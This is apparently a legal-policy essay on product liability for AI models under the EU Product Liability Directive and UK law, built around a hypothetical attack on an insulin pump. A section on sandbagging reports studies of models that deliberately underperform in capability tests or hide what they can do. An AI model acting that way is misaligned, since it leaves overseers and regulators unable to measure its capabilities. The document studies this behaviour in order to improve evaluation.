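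*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the most a model can do. Further training depends on examples of success, and there are none for a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a task may also learn the missing part from something it reads during a run. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of. If nobody at the producer had considered medical devices, a larger budget would have paid for more tests of other dangers.

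Testers may also lack things that an attacker has, such as knowledge of an undisclosed flaw in a particular pump. They can partly make up for this by planting a flaw in a test pump, describing it to the model and seeing whether the model can work out the rest of the attack. This shows how much the model would help an attacker who knew of such a flaw, but not which flaws or other resources are available to attackers. The method works less well when the missing resource is specialised hardware or a large collection of secret data.

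Testers are often short of time as well. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects figures on how long outside testers had. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Google let outside groups test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", without access to its weights. In October 2024, Google's researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the SQLite flaw, after months of work on their scaffold. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A producer can fit more runs into 20 days by using more computers, but it cannot speed up the invention of a better method as much.

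### Models that underperform in tests

The calculations so far assume that the model makes a real attempt at the task. A model that deliberately performs below its ability in a test is "sandbagging", and even thousands of runs might then measure only that reduced performance.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further training could recover the hidden skills of password-locked models, a kind that Hofstätter and colleagues also built. Each model imitated a much weaker one unless it was given the password. The experimenters then trained the models on good answers without using the password.

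On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one hidden skill could also bring out others, even those behind a different password. But examples from a mediocre model recovered only part of the performance, which is a problem if a model is better than any expert who could write the examples. The experiments did not measure what tools or a better scaffold might add.

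In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem more realistic by having one team build the models and another investigate them. The investigators did not know which of the five models underperformed. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, they classified one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right.

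In a study by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct example restored the full performance of every model built to underperform. The investigators still made mistakes because the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been built to underperform. This matters less to a producer that only wants to know what its model can do, since it can train the model and measure the result whatever the cause. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models built to underperform than in models that develop the behavior on their own. The study's ten models and one team of investigators are also too few to estimate a success rate.

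Mahran (2026) proves a more general limit in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If a model can make every distinction that the evaluator can, and imitates a weaker model exactly, no test of its behaviour can tell the two apart. Better prompts and harder questions do not help. The proof covers only what an evaluator can learn by observing replies, so it is compatible with the success of methods that change the model, such as further training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports another such method, in which switching off selected parts of a model recovered suppressed performance and hardly changed performance under honest conditions.

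Current models can often recognise a test, but this does not mean that they underperform on it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the test more realistic only 2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. More realistic simulations raised this to 7%. The tests measured misbehaviour rather than dangerous skills, and the researchers say that current models rarely appear to game their evaluations. In a dispute about a model today, a poor scaffold or a small budget is therefore more likely to explain a missed capability than deliberate concealment.

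### Estimating what nobody tested

Developers can sometimes estimate an upper limit on the danger without trying every possible attack, for example by using testers who are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists probably would too.

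This argument works best for a hosted model, because testers can use a helpful-only version and train the model further, which attackers cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that with open weights, attackers have much the same access as the testers. A state's hackers may also be more skilled than any team a company can hire, and their abilities are secret. The comparison holds only for the time of testing, since attackers may later use methods that the contractors did not have.

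Another approach is to forecast rare harmful answers from a smaller test. A prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer on the first try may still do so once in a thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt, takes the ten highest values, and extrapolates to a larger number of prompts. The method relies on the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinking by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

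Suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the most effective of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln(0.001) ≈ 6.9 and −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6, so the factor is 1.5. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts | −ln(p) for the most effective | Its success rate p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

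When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it can estimate the effect of many more people trying the same kind of thing but not of somebody trying something new.

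AISI has called for similar methods to predict long runs from shorter ones. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) attempts this, using the early part of a run and measures of the model's general capability to estimate what the remaining budget would add. Researchers can also forecast from smaller models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes fine-tuning small models on a task, which makes a capability appear earlier than it otherwise would. Researchers use the resulting pattern to predict whether the capability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. All such forecasts depend on the trend continuing, and a new scaffold can break it.

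The remaining option is to test again after release. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget a model will have in use. The producer of a hosted model can do this because it sets that budget, although a customer may get around the limit by saving the agent's notes and starting a new run. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, so that the developer can respond if the model becomes dangerous. A producer can also release a model in stages. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it planned further testing before a broader release.

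If a later test reveals a danger in an open-weight model, the producer cannot recall the copies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues for thorough elicitation before an open release. It also recommends that providers publish their results as lower bounds on capability and disclose the test conditions. For example, OpenAI reports that in testing, two versions of GPT-5.6 could find software flaws but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on their own. A reader needs to know the scaffold, the budget and the number of runs to judge how much that failure rules out.

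### Not looked for, findable at a price, or beyond known methods

The capabilities that testers miss fall into three classes, according to what it would have taken to find them before release.

| Class | Situation before release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not looked for | A known method would have found the capability at modest cost, but nobody used it | The model succeeds in one run in ten at 50 million tokens, and the producer stopped at 2.5 million |
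| Findable at a price | A known method would have found it, but only with a great deal of money, time or expertise | The model succeeds once in 10,000 runs, or only after costly training on specialist data |
| Beyond known methods | Nobody had a method that would have found it | The model succeeds only with a technique that someone invented after release |

The first two classes differ by degree. A few thousand dollars is little to a company that trains large models but may be a lot to a small developer. A capability can also move from one class to another as methods spread. Hostile fine-tuning before an open release was a new idea for many developers in 2025, but by March 2027 the producer in the pump case could have read how OpenAI did it.

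The last class is smaller than it first appears. The attack in December proves that a method existed by then, but the method may already have been available in March. If the scaffold in variant B is simple and uses standard tools, the producer could have built it before release. If it depends on a technique that researchers first described in the autumn, the producer could not have copied it, but might still have found the capability another way, for instance by training the model on similar attacks. To show that the capability was beyond known methods, an expert would have to rule out those other routes too, using only what people knew in March.

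## When an unfound capability counts as undiscoverable in law

A court considers the development-risk defence only after finding the model defective. The producer must then prove that nobody could have discovered the defect in time. Under Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the producer is not liable if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The article also specifies the times at which that knowledge counts, and the outcome can depend on them if the producer still runs the model.

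The defence began as a political compromise. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau traces it to thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. A 1976 draft of the first product liability directive would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have detected. The European Parliament proposed an exemption in 1979, governments disagreed, and the 1985 directive included the defence but let each member state exclude it.

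Under Article 18, states can still exclude the defence, with conditions. A state may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must cover only specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the state may have to wait six months while the Commission considers it. A country could therefore remove the defence for AI models alone. In Finland, which excludes it altogether, a producer cannot escape liability by proving that a capability was undiscoverable.

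### Whose knowledge counts

Two judgments on the similar wording of the 1985 directive settle part of the defence's meaning. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the test covers the most advanced knowledge, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the particular producer knew. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the Queen's Bench Division considered the defence in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors had known that transfusions could pass on the infection before anyone had identified the virus or could test for it. Mr Justice Burton held that a producer who keeps supplying a product with a known risk does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which bags are infected. The law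 firm CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* describes this as the first major British decision on strict liability, though the decision does not bind courts in the EU.

An AI producer therefore cannot rely on common industry practice as a defence. If every large developer stopped its tests at 2.5 million tokens, although published research showed that models keep improving beyond that point, the research would set the standard. Even a small company could not plead that it was unaware of the research.

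It is less clear what counts as accessible. The classic example of inaccessible knowledge is a finding in a local Chinese-language journal in Manchuria, but Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation now makes it hard to plead ignorance of foreign research. Much of what people know about scaffolds is in public code and forum posts, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch GitHub, Reddit, X and agent leaderboards for new techniques. A producer could hardly call a scaffold inaccessible if it had been on GitHub for months. It could more easily say that of a rival's secret technique, or of a flaw in a pump that only a criminal group knows about. The European Court of Justice left difficult cases, such as a paper that appeared the day before the release, to national courts.

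The producer's own unpublished results should also count, because a capability its staff had already found was discoverable, even if nobody else knew about it. The claimant may obtain those results through disclosure. Under Article 9, the court can order a producer to hand over trade secrets, can take measures to keep them confidential, and can require technical evidence in a form that people can understand.

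### Knowledge in March or in December

Under the 1985 directive, only the moment when the product went into circulation counted. Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive refers to the moment of release or the period during which the manufacturer controlled the product. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether the producer may choose between them. If a researcher publishes a new scaffold design in September 2027 and the attacker uses it in December, a producer with a free choice would pick the March release date, which would make the September paper irrelevant. If the whole period of control counts, the producer of a hosted model must show that the defect was still undiscoverable in December.

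The second reading is better. Knowledge normally accumulates, so a producer free to choose the date would always pick the earliest one, and the words about control would have no effect. The preamble to the Commission's 2022 draft, which Izquierdo Grau quotes, also referred to knowledge available while the product was within the manufacturer's control. For a downloaded model, the period should end when the weights leave the producer. But if being able to publish an update is enough to count as control, the period may last until December for that model too.

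### What "could be discovered" leaves out

Article 11(1)(e) does not mention cost, so its wording does not protect a producer that knew how to find a capability but thought the search too expensive. In its case against the United Kingdom, the Commission argued that the defence requires proof that no one could have discovered the defect, but the Court did not rule on expense.

Discoverability must have a limit, because a tester with unlimited runs could eventually find almost anything a model can do. Nobody "could" carry out a search that needs more computers than exist. If a company could pay for the search, the claimant has the better argument that the capability was discoverable. Whether a test was worth its price is a question of reasonable care, and liability under the Directive does not depend on care.

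The British version gives a producer more room to argue that finding a defect would have cost too much. Under section 4(1)(e) of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence succeeds if "a producer of products of the same description" could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". A small developer might argue that nobody would expect it to spend $300,000 looking for a one-in-10,000 success on a single task. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's complaint that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, because British courts could still read the Act in line with the directive and the Commission had found no judgment in which they had not done so. The comparison with similar producers matters less for the most advanced models, since the few companies that make them have much of the most advanced knowledge. The dates may matter more, because the defence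 depends on knowledge at "the relevant time", which for a producer is when it supplied the product, and the Act has no equivalent of the Directive's period of control.

American courts ask instead whether the risk was foreseeable. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the foreseeability of AI harm depends largely on how diligently a system's creators study it, and that they currently have little incentive to do so. Unlike consumers, creators know to expect unexpected behaviour. A claimant could use this to argue that a company cannot make a harm unforeseeable by declining to look for it. But Rane is proposing how the law should develop, and a court may still want proof that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

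### How precisely must anyone have known the risk?

The producer and the claimant can agree on all of this and still disagree about how specifically to describe the risk that had to be discoverable. The producer will argue that in March nobody knew the model could disable an insulin pump, and nobody had the scaffold that later made it succeed. The claimant will answer that the whole field knew released models become more capable with more computing power and better software, so only the form of the danger was unknown.

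| Description of the risk | Known in March 2027? | Effect on the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Something harmful may emerge | Yes, as for any new model | Almost never available |
| More computing or a better scaffold may let the model carry out attacks that it failed in tests | Yes, with measurements | Usually fails for hacking |
| This model can disable networked medical devices | Only if available tests would have shown it | Depends on the methods available |
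| This model can exploit this flaw in this pump with this scaffold | No | Almost always available |

The blood case favours the claimant. Doctors knew that transfusions could give patients hepatitis, but they had not at first identified the virus and could not tell which bags were infected. Burton treated the defect as generic, so knowing of it in general was enough. By 2026, AI developers likewise knew that models could help with cyberattacks and that larger budgets and better scaffolds made them better at it. The claimant can therefore cite the measurements by AISI and by McFadyen and colleagues to argue that gains after release were normal for models of this kind.

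The producer will object that a new model differs from a new bag of blood. The bags came from one process, and in the judge's illustration one in a hundred was infected. A new model is a new design, so measurements of earlier models describe other products. Everyone who makes something new also knows that it may have hidden faults, just as drug companies know that new drugs can have unexpected side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to rule out the defence, nobody could ever use it, yet lawmakers kept it in 2024. Even Burton, who read the defence very narrowly, accepted that it protects producers against unknown risks and that its purpose was to avoid discouraging innovation.

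This objection defeats the broadest description in the table. The test in the article is whether anyone could discover "the defectiveness", and suspecting that any product may have some defect does not amount to discovering it. Izquierdo Grau takes almost the opposite view, that the defence should be removed for products with AI or that courts should read it very restrictively. One reason is that a producer could otherwise use AI's unpredictability to escape liability. But this argument was about the 2022 draft. The final text expressly covers software and keeps the defence without an exception for it, so a court can read the defence narrowly but cannot abolish it.

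The second description in the table survives the objection because it is much more specific. It names a kind of harm and the route by which the danger appears, and researchers had measured how large the effect could be. A producer can use that knowledge to decide which tests to run and which safeguards to add, but it can't do so knowing only that "something may emerge". A court could therefore ask whether accessible knowledge covered this kind of harm, by this route, with a gain of roughly this size. The blood service had comparable knowledge of hepatitis. Under this test, the defence would still be available for a new kind of harm, or for a jump far beyond anything researchers had reported.

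The size of the gain will often be the hardest part to judge. METR and Google's Naptime team got very different gains from better scaffolds because they started from different baselines. A producer that tests its model in a poor setup should expect outsiders to get much better results. If it uses the best public scaffolds, generous budgets and further training, a huge later gain is surprising. Careful testing does not establish the defence by itself, because the standard is objective, but it leaves fewer undetected dangers that known methods would have revealed.

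A claimant who describes the risk too generally will also have trouble earlier in the case, when proving a defect, because people can hardly expect a specific safeguard against a danger that nobody can describe. The claimant does better to argue that the field knew models were gaining hacking skills after release, and that this model still wasn't trained to refuse attacks on medical devices. This is specific enough to support a finding of defect, and it still describes the risk generally enough to defeat the defence.

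On Burton's reading of the 1985 directive, a producer cannot use the development-risk defence for a known risk, but its product may not be defective at all if the public fully knows of the risk and accepts it. In the blood case, only the medical profession knew of the risk, which was not enough. An AI producer is in much the same position as the blood service if its engineers expect later gains in capability but its customers and bystanders have never heard of them. It loses the defence and cannot show that the public accepted the danger.

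### The documents a court would read

Much of the evidence about what developers knew will come from their own safety frameworks, which describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

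Some frameworks account for later capability gains. Microsoft committed to retesting models at least every six months to keep up with improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Naver set an interval of three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Anthropic's May 2025 policy used both a fixed six-month interval and a trigger based on compute. Retesting for better tools makes little sense unless one expects that a model might turn out to be more capable than the first test showed, so these commitments are good evidence for the claimant that the field knew of the risk.

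Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, but the old version is still evidence of what was known when it was published. A court should use the version in force at release to establish what a producer promised. It can use every version that was public by then, including other companies' policies, to establish what the field knew.

The same review gives producers only weak evidence that a danger was undiscoverable. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on how improvements after training affect capability assessments, and none committed its company to a process for identifying entirely new kinds of risk. A producer could argue that if nobody in the industry had such a process, nobody could have found the danger. But the scores measure what companies promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues warn that actual practice may be better or worse. The defence also depends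 on the state of knowledge, not on what the industry usually does.

The rule may penalise candour, because a company that writes about later gains supplies evidence against itself. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, and regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. The objective standard also limits what a company gains by keeping quiet. If Microsoft has published its reasons for retesting, a competitor that publishes nothing still has access to them.

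The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is stronger evidence for claimants because it is public and written for the whole industry. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the riskiest models. Signatories accept that they should consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software others may integrate a model into and the computing power available when it runs. Those are the two things that changed in variants A and B. When signatories review their frameworks, they must also consider how people are likely to use their models over the next twelve months, and the attack on the pump came nine months after release.

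The Code also sets a standard for elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Their efforts must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The measures it lists include adjusting the computing budget, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. A producer that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would struggle to show that it had met this standard.

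A producer that complied fully with the Code can cite this in its defence. If state-of-the-art elicitation found nothing, that is some evidence that current knowledge could not reveal the defect. But the European Commission allows signatories to match their effort to the risk and lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, whereas the defence makes no allowance for a company's size. The Code's duty to consider other software also covers only what is reasonably foreseeable. A small producer could therefore comply fully with the Code and still lose because a more thorough test, using published methods, would have found the capability.

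Goemans and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, write that developers typically try to anticipate later gains but "cannot predict all the ways in which their models will be used". Both sides of a liability case can use this sentence. The claimant will cite the first half as an acknowledgement that developers expect such gains, and the producer will cite the second half to show that even a leading laboratory cannot foresee them all. Both are right, because a developer can expect a kind of risk without foreseeing every form it takes. The sentence therefore cannot settle how precisely somebody had to know the danger. It is also part of an argument for regulating more than models, and was not meant to define what testers could have found in a given case.

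Goemans and colleagues' discussion of forecasting is more useful to a court. They consider gains from more computing the most promising to forecast, because performance follows measurable trends. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. For gains from restricted assets, such as classified data, even the present effect is difficult to estimate. So a producer's claim that nobody could have discovered a capability is weakest when the attacker only used more computing, and strongest when the attacker had restricted assets.

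### What the defence covers

The defence does not cover a capability that the producer simply did not look for. This is the usual result in variant A, where only the token budget has grown. If the attacker used 50 million tokens, the producer could easily have tested at that budget. AISI had published experiments at the same limit a year before the release. The producer also controlled the hosted model until December, so it cannot rely on its ignorance in March, and the defence fails whichever date the court uses.

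If a capability could have been found but only through an expensive search, the defence should still fail under the Directive. Suppose the attack in variant A took a billion tokens, or succeeded only once in 10,000 runs. Finding it would have cost far more, but everyone in the field knew the method. A British court might be more sympathetic to a small developer. If the necessary search was too large for anyone to complete, the producer has a real argument under either law.

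Variant B can fall into any of the three classes. If the scaffold combines a command line, notes and a loop, the producer could have built something similar in March, and the defence fails. The defence should succeed if the scaffold depends on a technique that researchers first described in the autumn, and two further conditions hold. First, the producer's expert runs the March weights in every scaffold that was public in March, with larger budgets and further training, and the model fails every time. Second, the new technique produces a gain far larger than anyone had reported for a well-tested model. A court that follows the blood case more closely could still treat all hacking gains from better scaffolds as one known risk. The producer would also lose if the court found that the producer still controlled the downloaded weights in the autumn, because the new technique was accessible by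 then.

In variant C, the development-risk defence matters only if the further training drew out a capability the released weights already had. If the training taught the model the capability, the producer can argue instead that the defect arose after release. If a few general examples are enough to draw the capability out, the producer could have found it before release. The defence then fails, because OpenAI's account of its tests on gpt-oss had already made the method accessible.

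The producer has a better case if the attacker's training data included an undisclosed flaw in the pump, since no accessible knowledge would have revealed it. But the producer could have trained and tested the model on a planted flaw instead. To use the defence, the producer would have to show that even this test would probably have found nothing.

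## Producer, tool builder or user under European law

A producer without a defence may not be the only one who has to pay. In variant B of the pump case a tool builder supplied the scaffold, and in variant C somebody trained the weights further. Under the European Union's Directive, a court would work out who else is responsible by asking:

1. whether the use that led to the harm was reasonably foreseeable;
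2. whether the model is a component of somebody else's product;
3. whether anyone substantially modified the model and then supplied the result;
4. whether a company can escape liability because the defect lies in another company's work.

### Foreseeable use

The court has to consider foreseeable use separately for the model and for the scaffold. A producer expects long runs if it charges by the token, scaffolds if it publishes instructions for connecting tools, and further training if its licence permits it. It cannot pass the claim on to the tool builder merely by showing that the model was harmless by itself.

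Hacker and Holweg take a position more favorable to producers in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, an article on who is responsible for modified AI models. They argue that a model's original provider is generally not liable for risks that emerge solely from how someone applies it, unless, for example, the provider failed to warn of known limitations. But a risk from a latent capability does not emerge solely from the application, because the capability is at least partly in the model. The principle therefore protects the producer only if the danger came from the scaffold or the new training data.

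### The model as a component

A component is any item, including software, integrated into or connected to a product. Under Article 8(1), the manufacturer of the finished product is liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or consented to someone else doing so. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the finished product defective.

The tool builder's liability in variant B therefore depends on how it supplies its software. If it sells a complete agent with the open-weight model inside, it is liable for the whole agent, including a hidden danger in a model it did not train. If it sells only a scaffold and users connect a model of their choice, it is liable only for the scaffold, because making a connection possible does not amount to consenting to it. A scaffold that automatically downloads a default model probably counts as a complete agent.

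The producer of a defective model is liable even if somebody else integrated it into a finished product. According to the preamble by the European Parliament and Council, a victim can claim from a component's manufacturer even if the component was integrated outside the control of the finished product's manufacturer, provided that the component is itself a product.

The Directive excludes non-commercial free software, so it does not cover some tool builders. According to the preamble, this exclusion usually applies to software that a non-profit organisation gives away. If a company builds a volunteer's free scaffold into a paid product, the company is liable for the scaffold's defects and the volunteer is not. If the attacker downloads the scaffold directly from the volunteer, nobody is liable for it under the Directive.

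The victim may also have trouble finding a producer to sue in Europe, since many producers are American or Chinese. Article 8(1)(c) allows a claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who probably counts under Article 8(1)(c). But the Act exempts most free and open-source models from this requirement unless they pose a "systemic risk", so someone harmed by a smaller open-weight model may have no representative to sue.

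### More tokens, a scaffold or further training

A person becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then, in the course of business, supply it or put it into service. The Directive defines "substantial modification" but not "modification", and it is doubtful that everything people do to a model after release counts as a modification.

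A customer who pays for more tokens uses the model for longer but does not modify it, just as driving a car further does not modify the car. Hacker and Holweg likewise class changes to a model's settings as minor adjustments that usually do not matter. A producer that raises the limit for everyone does change its product, but this does not make any customer a manufacturer. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens can greatly improve a model's performance at hacking, so a producer that never assessed the effect might have made a substantial modification. The preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, supplied on the day of the change. A model released before 9 December 2026 could therefore come under the new rules, and a new ten-year period for claims would begin.

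A scaffold is harder to classify. It does not change the weights, and Article 4(5) lists the "integration, inter-connection or supply of a component" separately from the "modification of the product", which suggests that connecting a model to tools is not a modification. But the definition of a substantial modification refers to changes in a product's performance, and a scaffold can greatly change performance. Hacker and Holweg count custom instructions and document retrieval as modifications, but insubstantial ones unless they create a major risk. On that approach, a scaffold designed to attack medical devices could be a substantial modification.

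The separate wording in Article 4(5) is the better guide, and following it takes little away from victims, because a commercial tool builder is already the manufacturer of its scaffold, and of the whole agent if it also supplies the model.

Further training changes how the model itself behaves, so it is a modification. It is less obvious who made the modification when a customer trains a hosted model through the producer's own service. The producer performs or authorises that training and keeps the weights, so the change is within its control and the customer does not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2).

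Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law should treat all such training as reconfiguring a model's capabilities, rather than using those it already has. This claim is too general, because experiments show that training sometimes teaches a capability and sometimes only draws out one the model already has. But the Directive's definition does not depend on this difference. Training that only draws out a hidden capability can still change how the product performs and how dangerous it is.

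### When careful foresight counts against the producer

A modification is substantial if product-safety law classes it as such. If that law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) requires that the modification:

- changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee; and
- creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

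Lawyers can disagree about which law applies. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has a similar test but covers consumer products, and it is uncertain whether these include software sold on its own. Hacker and Holweg prefer the AI Act's definition because the Act is more specific and both regimes would then use the same concept. But that definition was written for complete AI systems, and Hacker and Holweg apply it to models only by analogy. If the Act sets no threshold for models, a court should use the Directive's own test.

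This test can penalise a careful producer. Suppose one producer's risk assessment states that users may train its model on attack data, and that the model may then be able to disable medical devices. Another producer's assessment does not mention further training. A company trains both models on the same data and sells the results. It becomes a manufacturer of the second model, because nobody had foreseen the change. It may not become a manufacturer of the first, so the careful producer may face the victim without a co-defendant. The careful producer's assessment also helps the victim show that the use was foreseeable and the danger discoverable.

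This problem is smaller than it looks, for three reasons. Someone who sells the altered model under their own brand presents themselves as its manufacturer, so Article 4(10) makes them one, however small the change. A court could also require the assessment to have covered this particular change, not just further training in general. Finally, losing a co-defendant does not make a careful producer liable, because the victim must still prove that the producer's model was defective.

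Leaving the danger out of the assessment is risky too. The AI Act requires the producer of a very capable model to assess systemic risks. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It is unclear whether the duty to assess systemic risks is such a requirement, but a producer would be unwise to omit the danger on the assumption that it is not.

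### The AI Act's much higher threshold

Under the AI Act, somebody who modifies a model can take on the duties of its provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this normally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

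Ordinary further training falls far below this threshold. If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. Further training that uses 1% as much computing as the original takes 6 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than that 1%. In variant C, the person who trained the model further would almost certainly not become its provider under the AI Act.

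The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large modifications change the systemic risk. It does not say that the provider is expected to foresee the effects of every smaller modification. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of danger, since, as Hacker and Holweg point out, even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They would keep the threshold but add a simple assessment of the consequences, so that a small modification with a major new risk also counts.

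They would also make every new provider under the AI Act a new manufacturer under the Directive. This is workable with their own test, but with the Commission's threshold alone, almost nobody who trains a model further would be liable as a manufacturer, however dangerous the result. The threshold spares small firms paperwork, which is not a good reason to deny an injured person compensation. Fortunately for victims, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines apply solely to the AI Act and are not legally binding.

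### Blaming the other company's part

Under Article 11(1)(f), the manufacturer of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions it received from the finished product's manufacturer. The producer can use this defence if the tool builder's agent includes a ready-made attack on the pump, but not if the scaffold is only a loop with a command line.

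The difficult case is an attack that needs both, as most successful ones did in the earlier replacement test. The defect is then partly attributable to the agent's design. But the producer has the burden of proof, and Article 8(1) expressly lets the victim claim against both companies, so the defence should fail unless the design alone explains the defect.

If the attacker connected the model to the scaffold, the victim sues over the model as a separate product, and this defence does not apply. The producer instead has to argue that the model was not defective.

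Article 11(1)(g) gives a modifier a similar defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with a new engine and faulty old brakes. A neural network has no separate parts of this kind, and further training may change every weight slightly. Even an adapter, which adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones intact, can change how the whole model behaves. A court would do better to ask whether the unmodified model had the same defect.

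Hacker and Holweg would hold only the modifier liable if the original model does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. If it does, they would hold the original provider liable, and if the provider and modifier both contributed, both may be liable. They would test the original model under standard conditions, which could easily miss a latent capability, so the expert should use the attacker's scaffold and token budget instead. If the unmodified model then succeeds about as often as the modified one, the modifier has a good defence. If it needed even a little training to succeed, the modification did affect the relevant part, but the producer may still be liable for releasing a model that was so easy to make dangerous.

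The expert needs a copy of the original model. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where producers could deposit copies, with a legal presumption against those who do not. The proposal would require new legislation, but it would be useful for hosted models, which outsiders cannot otherwise preserve.

### A crime by somebody else

Under Article 13(1), a company cannot reduce its liability by arguing that an attacker or other third party also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a security flaw in a product. The victim can recover the whole loss from the manufacturer, even if a criminal did most of the harm.

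The rule applies only if a defect in the product and the third party's act together caused the damage, so it does not make the model's producer liable for every crime. The wearer first has to show that the product was defective and that the defect helped cause the damage. The preamble's example also fits the pump's maker better than the model's producer.

To prove causation, the wearer must show that the missing safeguard made a difference. The producer may reply that the attacker would simply have used another model, and the replacement test described earlier is relevant evidence. The producer may also argue that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link. The Directive does not define causation, so national courts will probably start from their own rules. The wearer's best answer is that the safeguard was meant to stop such attacks, so if people were entitled to expect that protection, the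 crime should not excuse the producer's failure to provide it.

The presumptions in Article 10 help the wearer somewhat. Once the defect is established, the court must presume causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. Under the preamble, however, whether damage is typical is judged mainly from similar cases, and there may be few by December 2027. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove may be more useful, because under the preamble a claimant in an AI case can show that difficulty without explaining the system's particular characteristics.

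Under Article 13(2), however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly to blame. If the pump's maker had supplied a security update and the wearer negligently failed to install it, the maker could rely on this article. The model's producer could too, because the article covers any fault of the injured person, although the preamble's example concerns an update from the company that the victim is suing.

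### Sharing the bill

If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim recover the full amount from any of them. In the pump case, the liable companies may include the pump's maker, which is probably the easiest to sue. According to the preamble, people may expect particularly high safety from life-sustaining medical devices.

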